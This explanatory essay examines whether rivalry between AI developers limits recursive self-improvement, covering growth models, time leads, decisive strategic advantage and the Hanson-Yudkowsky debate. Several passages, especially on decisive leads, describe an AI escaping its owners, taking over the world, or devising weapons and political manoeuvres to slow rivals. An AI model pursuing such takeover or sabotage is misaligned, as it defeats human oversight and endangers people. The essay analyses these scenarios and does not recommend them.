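# Does Competition Between AI Systems Limit Their Self-Improvement?

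## Self-improvement, takeoff and the place of rivals

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. Each round may change the existing system's code or training, or produce a new successor. Many AI researchers think this loop could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and some expect the first system that starts improving this way to outpace all others. A self-improving AI would probably have rivals, since several companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and they compete for the same customers, staff and chips. People disagree about whether that competition limits self-improvement, partly because they interpret the question differently.

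### Good's argument and the growth equation

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

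That isn't yet enough for an explosion. Each system might build a better one while the gains shrink from round to round, and then the series fizzles. What matters is how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement, and economists have a standard way of writing that down:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. If the first doubling of capability takes two years, r alone determines how capability grows after that.

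| r | Effect of doubling A on the speed of progress | Length of successive doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1.4 times as fast | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 years... | about 150 years |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 2, 2, 2, 2 years... | 20 years |
| 2 | 4 times as fast | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years... | just under 4 years |

With r below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r equal to 1, doublings come at a steady interval, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r above 1, they come faster each time, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, so the curve turns vertical at a definite date. The bottom row matches a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In that model, AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so each doubling of chip speed halves the wait for the next, and the model reaches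 infinity at the end of year four. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something the model leaves out must limit growth before that date.

The models Ord reviews derive r by treating the AI itself as the research workforce, whose size is the available computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort, so doubling the workforce less than doubles its output. A number λ, at most 1, captures this effect. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which a number β captures. With computing power held fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. So r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, that is, when the extra research labour from a better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next idea.

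Nobody has measured this well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for "returns to research effort", based on the history of three subfields of AI research. The paper also calls this quantity r, but it is different from the r in the equation above, so the estimates can't go straight into that equation. The dividing line is again 1. If the estimates held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions, and Chan and colleagues themselves list possible obstacles: shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more.

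Ord's main contribution is to bring in the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to build its successor, including any training runs. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in steps. If the steps can't get shorter than some minimum, such as a month or a day, then only finitely many fit before any given date, and the curve never turns vertical, however large the gain at each step. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Growth could still climb from its human-driven rate to a much higher machine-driven one, hold there for a while, and then level off as the room for improvement runs out.

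### Takeoff, polarity and decisive advantage

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days, weeks or a few months, leaving governments and competitors little chance to respond. A slow one takes years or decades. People who agree that AI will end up far above human ability can disagree completely about how fast the takeoff will be, in large part because they disagree about the value of r and the minimum generation time.

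Takeoff can end in a unipolar outcome, where one AI system dominates, or a multipolar one, where several systems check one another. The speed of takeoff doesn't determine which occurs, since two systems could rise together within a month, or one could slowly gain control over thirty years. But speed still matters, because a rival a few months behind misses much more of a fast takeoff than of a slow one. One reason Ord gives for worrying about self-improvement is that it widens the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

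The most extreme lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination. A company could have the best AI for years, and take most of the profits, without coming close to this. But Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion might let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They argue that states, companies and branches of government can keep one another in check only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the rest, and that the spread of capabilities to other actors could help preserve those checks.

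Good wrote about one machine and its descendants, and the growth equation likewise has a single A, so neither includes a second system that the first could copy, trade with or fight. That simplification is reasonable when asking whether an explosion is possible at all, but it leaves open what happens when there are two systems.

### Three claims about competition

"Competition limits self-improvement" can mean at least three things: that rivals keep any one system from getting far ahead, that rivalry slows AI progress as a whole, or that an AI facing stronger competitors, or the prospect of a successor stronger than itself, would choose not to improve. These claims are easy to confuse, which leads to wrong conclusions. For example, evidence that no single company will dominate doesn't show that anyone will have more time to prepare.

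Competition between AI labs can speed up progress while keeping the leader's advantage small. If a lab working alone doubles the capability of its AI every year, the AI is 16 times as capable after four years. Now suppose the lab has a rival that is always three months behind, and both double their AI's capability every six months because they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. After four years, the leader's AI has reached 256 times its starting capability, and the rival's has reached 181 times that same starting level. The leader is still ahead by a factor of about 1.4, the same as on the first day.

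The opposite combination is also possible. If two labs split a fixed supply of chips and share nothing, both may advance more slowly than a single lab with all the chips would, while the better lab still widens its lead.

Whether an AI would choose to improve itself is a separate question from whether its surroundings allow it. An AI might want to improve and find no way to do so, or its owner might train a successor even though the AI is reluctant.

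### Where self-improvement stands in late 2026

The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) identifies the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. There is now a fair amount of evidence on this speedup, but it is mixed.

AI does much of the work of AI development. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This measure can overstate AI's contribution, because people may still decide what to write and check the result. A stricter measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose at Anthropic from 1% to 26% between March and August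 2026.

The tasks that AI models can complete are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that are largely in software. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

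It is harder to say how much of this carries over to research. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result matters for self-improvement because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports a gap on ordinary work as well. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal tasks and 41 times those Google measured on its own.

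Long tasks and large shares of code are only inputs, though. The loop has closed, at least partly, if they have made AI progress itself faster. The most direct attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are getting better at tasks with clear answers about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Some acceleration therefore looks likely, but its size is uncertain.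 METR also found no obvious bottleneck ahead, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their quick succession, with four released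 in about five weeks. He was speaking in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on November 29, and he did not claim that the process runs without people. The two statements may be compatible, since AI that helps to tune and debug models could bring releases forward without changing the long-run trend. The index is better evidence of pace than an interview remark because it tracks progress over time.

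If METR and Google are both right, two leading developers were getting very different returns from automated research in the same autumn. That difference could let one pull ahead, unless the other can copy what works. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind when it redacted parts of METR's report, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

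A faster pace does not yet amount to an explosion either. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that readers drew from the Anthropic findings. Davidson updated strongly towards the first, that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but only moderately towards the second, that progress would keep accelerating after full automation with no additional chips. A doubling of pace from extra AI labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop gains at once, but such a shortage could still limit them later. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that 2027 will bring an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers, provided that nobody deliberately slows down.

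Researchers took the prospect seriously before any of these results. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample leans towards people who care about the subject, since the team invited 182 people and recruited some of them through its own contacts.

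The interviewees disagreed about how competition would affect the release of models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such models, half expected companies to keep them to themselves and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. The most common reason for release, given in 10, was the need for revenue and investment, and some interviewees thought that no developer could afford to hold a model back while others were selling theirs. Three doubted that secrecy would work for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other labs make the same discoveries independently.

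## What it means to be ahead

A company that keeps its best model to itself is trying to protect a lead. That lead can be measured as the difference between the leader's capability and the follower's, as the ratio of the two (the capability ratio), or as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability (the time lead). The choice of measure hardly matters in a slow-moving field, but in a takeoff a leader can pull away on one measure while losing ground on another.

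### Two identical systems, six months apart

Take two AI systems that both improve according to the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with the same k and the same r. They don't trade, copy or interfere with each other, and the follower does everything exactly six months after the leader. If L is the leader's capability and F the follower's, then

F(t) = L(t − 6 months)

and the time lead stays at six months, whatever r is. The time lead would also stay constant if the two started on the same day and one of them was simply more capable. In this equation the speed of improvement depends only on present capability, so once the weaker system gets to where the stronger one started, it follows the same path from there.

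The capability ratio does depend on r. When r = 1 and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always one doubling ahead, so the ratio is always 2. When r = 1/2, capability grows with the square of time, and a head start of six months counts for less and less as the years go by. When r = 2, the leader's curve turns vertical at some date T:

L(t) = 1 / (k(T − t))

The follower's curve turns vertical six months after that. Dividing one by the other gives

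L / F = 1 + (6 months) / (T − t)

which grows without limit as T approaches. For other values of r above 1, the whole right-hand side gets the exponent 1/(r − 1), and the ratio still has no ceiling.

| r | Time lead | Capability ratio | Difference in capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 6 months | 4 one year after the leader starts from zero, 1.8 after two years, 1.1 after ten | grows at a steady rate |
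| 1 | 6 months | always 2 | doubles every 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 a year before T, 7 a month before, 184 a day before | grows without limit |

The difference grows in every row, even where the follower is catching up in relative terms. A widening difference is therefore weak evidence that a rival is dropping out of contention.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to national economies. If the American and British economies grow at the same exponential rate, the American one stays eight times as large. If both follow the r = 2 curve, with no trade or copying between them, the larger one speeds up first. By the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by about 13%, and the ratio has risen from 8 to 71. The idea of a runaway leader comes from this isolated case. Trade and copying change the result a lot, as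 later sections explain.

Ratios and differences also depend on the scale used for capability, and there is no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so the programs' strength has grown exponentially. If two programs stay six months apart, the ratio of their strengths stays constant while the ratio of their Elo ratings falls towards 1. Ord also contrasts the average time between failures with the percentage of tasks done correctly. A system that fails once in a thousand tasks is ten times as good as one that fails once in a hundred by the first measure, but less than one percentage point better by the second.

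The time lead doesn't have this problem, because any two scales that rank the systems in the same order will give the same date for when the follower reaches the leader's present level. That is a good reason to prefer it. Its weakness is that a six-month lead can matter very little or a great deal, depending on what the leader gets done in that time.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the best-known attempt to work out what a time lead is worth, and it contains an instructive mistake. Kokotajlo argued that one project could become able to take over the world even if the takeoff was gradual and many projects shared in it. He started from a slogan of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean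 that no project would get far enough ahead to dominate, since others would always be close behind.

Kokotajlo began his reply with examples from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of around 1910. He concluded from cases like these that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world several times in the last 300 years. If history now runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, which technology companies often have.

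Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that a leading project can extend its lead without innovating faster than everyone else put together. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard the innovations it discovers, and it can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard has the most innovations to work with and adds to its hoard faster than the runner-up does, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

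Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks, spying or the pressure to earn money to speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project. He put the chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

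In his closing scenario, the leader starts one year ahead, and leaks and sales cut this to six months midway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range is far short of the 30 years he needed, unless progress had sped up further by then.

Kokotajlo found the bigger problem himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. If every project hoards all its ideas, and the speed of progress is proportional to the ideas a project can use (the r = 1 row of the table), the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing but its time lead stays fixed. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them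 increases, but they are still three seconds apart at the top.

Real projects don't keep all their ideas secret, which makes things worse for the leader. Kokotajlo imagines a leading project that discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public work. In the car comparison, nine-tenths of the leader's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

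The time lead is roughly the leader's hoard divided by the number of ideas the follower gains in a year. In a made-up example, public research gives every project 90 new ideas a year, and the leader finds another 10 while its rival finds none. A hoard of 270 ideas then puts the leader three years ahead. If everything goes ten times faster, the rival gains 900 ideas a year, and the same 270 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the leader would have to grow its hoard to 2,700, which would take more than 24 years at 100 in-house ideas a year.

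The historical half of the argument doesn't show that the lead is large enough either. Speeding up progress tenfold may well shrink the lead that conquest requires from 30 years to 3, but it also shrinks the project's lead from 3 years to 0.3, which is still only a tenth of what it needs. One reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, a speed-up that everyone shares leaves the leader with the same hoard of ideas and the same advantage as before.

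Kokotajlo still thinks that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but he gives no calculation. In the example above, raising the in-house share from 10% to 30% cuts the 24 years to a little over six, which is still too long for a takeoff of a few years. A 30% share would be enough only if something else helped, such as a hoard that makes the leader's own researchers faster without helping anyone else's. Automated research could have this effect if a company kept its best AI researchers for internal use.

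Another reader pointed out that hoarding gets easier if technology speeds up and spying doesn't, because a year of secrecy then protects many more ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter and would make a decisive lead more likely than in past accelerations, but he couldn't say whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the time lead.

### Counting a lead in generations

The most extreme entries in the table, with r = 2, come from the last days before the leader's curve turns vertical. Ord proves that a vertical curve requires exactly two things: the gains must add up without limit, and generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. No system could meet the second condition if generations have a minimum length.

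If each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. But if the generations take one month, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows past any limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date. Bigger gains in each generation can't make up for this. In one of Ord's examples, the AI's capability rises by an astronomically larger factor each generation, but the curve still never turns vertical because the generations shrink too slowly.

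Ord doesn't work through the case of two rivals, but his result implies a limit on how many generations ahead one can be for a given lead in time. The number of generations is the time lead divided by the generation time, so it is largest when generations are as short as possible. If generations can't get shorter than one month, a follower that is six months behind is at most six generations behind. If they can't get shorter than three months, it is at most two behind.

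The floor rules out an infinite gap, but a six-generation lead can still be large, depending on how much each generation improves on the last. If each system is 10% more capable than the one before, the leader is only 1.8 times as capable as the follower. If each is twice as capable, the ratio is 64, and if each is ten times as capable, it is a million. The gains could also grow from one generation to the next. Under one rule Ord considers, each round adds the square of present capability, so a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes ten trillion in the sixth generation.

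The capability gap between a leader and a follower can change even if the leader stays six months ahead. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and generations shorten from six months to one month. The six-month lag then grows from one generation to six, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 2 to 64. The ratio stops rising once generations can't get any shorter. If growth later levels off and the follower can reach the same plateau, the ratio eventually falls back to 1, though the leader stays six months ahead until it reaches the plateau.

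The minimum length of a generation depends on what the AI is changing. In Ord's examples, rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions takes seconds, developing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. A leader could therefore be thousands of software rewrites ahead but hardly more capable. He suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then convert a time lead into a number of generations, which they can't do now.

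### How large a lead is decisive

A leader might be 1.8 or 64 times as capable as its rival, and it is far from clear that either lead would let it dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states shouldn't race to build AGI, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. According to the paper, people who favour racing seem to imagine some level of capability at which an AI can dominate any weaker AI, including one just a level below. The paper suggests that dominance may instead depend on the size of the lead. An AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, a rival can deny the leader a decisive advantage by staying close, without catching up.

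Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. Better software doesn't produce these weapons quickly if robotics lags behind. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) adds that resisting domination usually takes less time than achieving it, since the follower only needs a way to block the leader. Wu's argument is plausible rather than a finding, and it fails where attack is much easier than defence.

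The most common historical example is the atomic bomb. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, yet it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), disagreed about why. One thought that the United States could have won by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that American bombers would have had to get past strong air defences.

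A third participant suggested that a government wouldn't gamble on even odds of world control or destruction, while a less risk-averse AI might. Since nobody made the attempt, we can't tell from this episode whether a four-year monopoly would have been enough. The episode does show that a state can have a very large lead in the most important weapon of its time without eliminating its rival.

Some people expect even a small lead in AI to be decisive because they expect an intelligence explosion. Once AI does the research, they argue, progress will compound so fast that any gap can only grow, and whoever gets there first can make even a small lead insurmountable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this outlook the "dominance doctrine". The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that "a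 lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

The claim that any gap can only grow is too strong. Amadori and colleagues describe the expected progress as exponentially compounding, but under exponential growth the difference widens while the ratio and the time lead stay constant. A small head start would produce a runaway leader only if feedback were stronger than exponential or if being first brought some further advantage. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) makes a similar distinction between temporary first-mover gains and self-reinforcing advantages.

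Aschenbrenner's version is more careful because it depends on speed. For a six-month lead to amount to the fifteen levels in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, the leader would have to climb one level about every twelve days. If each level required a new generation and each generation took a month, the leader would need to be fifteen months ahead. Much of the disagreement over whether a lead of months is enough is therefore about how long each generation takes and how much it adds.

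Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the explosion argument in a different way. They grant, for the sake of argument, that an explosion is likely, and say that a decisive strategic advantage still requires some person or group to remain in control of the leading AI. An explosion makes losing control more likely, so the country that wins the race may end up with no advantage at all. (They also think that rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, which later sections take up.)

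This is a serious point for a government deciding whether to race, but it doesn't show that the gap between the AI systems would stay small. An AI that had escaped its owners could also hold the advantage itself. Kokotajlo had that possibility in mind when he wrote about decisive leads, as he thought an unaligned AI in the leading project might take over the world.

A lead over the nearest rival is also different from a lead over everyone combined. In the same reading group, Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after becoming 1,000 times as productive, and would still account for only a modest fraction of world output after becoming 10,000 times as productive. If we treat capability as productivity in the worked case, with r = 2 and a six-month lag, the ratio reaches 10,000 about 26 minutes before the leader's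 curve turns vertical, which no realistic generation time allows. With monthly generations, the leader would need to become about 4.6 times as capable every month for six months to reach that ratio, which is extreme but less absurd than relying on the curve's last 26 minutes.

Another member of the group objected that a project might need to outproduce only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. The project could also steal what others make. Christiano thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm plunder everyone else. He made an exception for an abrupt and unexpected change in the importance of different resources, which could take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano also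 accepted that a major power, as opposed to a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take it over from inside, through lobbying and activism.

A country with a far larger economy than its rivals may still be unable to control them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, noted that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still can't impose its will on either, because both could answer with nuclear weapons. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece, conceded that he had overlooked this. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and would probably find a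 way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces eventually. He called this speculative. If he is right, the decisive advantage is the ability to disable those forces, and the size of the economy matters only because it helps a country develop that ability.

The leader also has to use its advantage before it expires. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, describes a natural first thought, which is to compare how quickly the first powerful AI gains power with how far behind the next one is. Wu notes that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 but the first bomb exploded only in 1945, which left other countries years to start their own work. Humans did that work, however, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that a superintelligence would be much quicker. If it calculated that a rival would match it in six months, it could spend the first three devising weapons or political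 manoeuvres to slow that rival down. The commenter thought a company might do the same to its domestic competitors, for instance by persuading the government to merge all their computing power into one national project that the company would run.

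## Whether one AI can outgrow the economy it trades with

Most of the leads calculated so far are for an AI that improves without buying anything. But AI developers buy chips, electricity and data from companies that also supply their rivals. If buying these things is faster than making them, an AI has to trade to improve quickly, and part of its progress then depends on how fast everyone else improves.

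### Why improving alone may be slow

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements to itself and use them only to build better tools, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

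Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

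He had made the general point earlier in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), which lists a "local singularity" alongside space colonies and other visions of a future where some part of the economy hardly needs the rest. In *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"* (2008), published during the debate, he granted that small isolated groups are getting more capable, but he expected connected groups, which are also improving, to stay far ahead. Hanson also argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that even a spectacular gain in one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only a little. For example, if writing code is a third of the work of developing a new chip, an AI that writes it instantly makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

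J. Storrs Hall, who works on nanotechnology and AI, reached a similar conclusion from the history of learning programs. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes fifty years of attempts to build a program that keeps improving itself, in which every program stopped improving at a low level. Hall thought the scientific community was the best evidence that unlimited learning is possible. A single mind can get set in its ways and stop learning, but a community contains people with many different biases, some of which will suit the next problem. He concluded that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before they could improve themselves without limit.

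In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall wrote that an AI as good as a human computer scientist adds one scientist to a field that is already trying to improve AI. Another chapter, *Kinds of Minds*, considers an AI equivalent to a thousand very bright people. Hall guessed that about a thousand top people were then working on the core questions of AI, so this system could improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving. It could instead use that time to earn $100 million a year or more. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015), Hall advised a young AI to specialise in what it does best and buy everything else, since the products on the market keep getting better and it would struggle to keep up with them alone.

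Two of Hall's assumptions are out of date. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but AI now writes most of the code at leading labs. He also counted one AI as one scientist, although a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model. A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky* made the same objection to Hanson, arguing that an AI could speed up the work around it by copying itself, without waiting for people. The community that Hall thought necessary could then exist inside one company. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so they would be a narrower community than the same number of human scientists, though it's hard to know how much that matters.

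Trade also matters less to an AI the further it gets ahead. In Hall's own example of comparative advantage, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. If you swap twelve widgets for eight of Joe's doohickeys, you save half an hour and Joe saves four hours. If you become ten times as fast at making both, the same swap saves you only three minutes. The trade is still worth making, but losing Joe would hardly slow you down.

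### Improvements that nobody else can use

Yudkowsky agreed with much of Hanson's view. In Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008), a firm like Engelbart's has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, so its fortunes depend on theirs. It can't improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper. Its improvements can compound only through work it does itself, so the more it does in-house, the more likely it is to outgrow the economy it trades with.

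His example of a group that could do nearly everything in-house was one with advanced nanotechnology, because a machine that can build things out of atoms, including solar cells and copies of itself, no longer needs suppliers. He thought AI was even more worrying. There might be a large stock of computing power that nobody yet knew how to use well, and the difference between one project and the next might be a few deep insights. AIs might also find it hard to trade improvements, because an idea that works inside one design may be useless in another. Even if they could trade, he thought this would not necessarily protect people, because the AIs might improve rapidly together and leave people behind.

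Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to a weak feedback loop. He compared Engelbart to someone who buys a bond whose yearly payments are too small to buy many more bonds. To test how strong a loop is, he suggested asking what would happen if its product suddenly got much better. Intel's engineers used computers to design chips, but he guessed that if someone had given them computers from ten years in the future, the next doubling would have taken 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers were software running on Intel's chips, chips six doublings better would make them work 64 times as fast.

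Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much each factor matters. Hanson listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that keep competitors close, such as leaks, shared standards and firms that need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of improvement. Hanson said he couldn't see why AIs would have more of this kind of advantage than human teams with tools.

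A commenter under Hanson's selections thought both were missing the most likely case, which is a company like Google that takes whatever is useful from the rest of the world, builds on it, and keeps some of the results private. Such a company gives up only the money it could have made by selling its private tools.

### Bostrom's equation

To work out how fast such a company's AI would improve, we need a model with both trade and private improvement. Ben Hoffman built one on top of an equation from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

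rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O / R

I stands for the system's intelligence. Optimisation power, O, is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and recalcitrance, R, is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. At the start, people supply most of the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes a "crossover" after which the AI itself supplies most of it. A smarter system then puts more effort into improving itself, which makes it smarter still.

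After the crossover we can replace O with I, which gives dI/dt = I / R. The shape of growth then depends on how R changes as the system improves. If R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability and intelligence rises linearly. If R halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. These are the cases r = 1, r = 0 and r = 2 of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r.

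Bostrom offered Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that this is doubtful evidence because the industry also kept spending more on chip development. Steady doublings would show falling recalcitrance only if the effort behind them stayed constant.

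### Dividing effort between earning and coding

Hoffman then splits intelligence into two ingredients. The AI has to buy its hardware, H, and has to write its software, S, itself:

I = S^α · H^β

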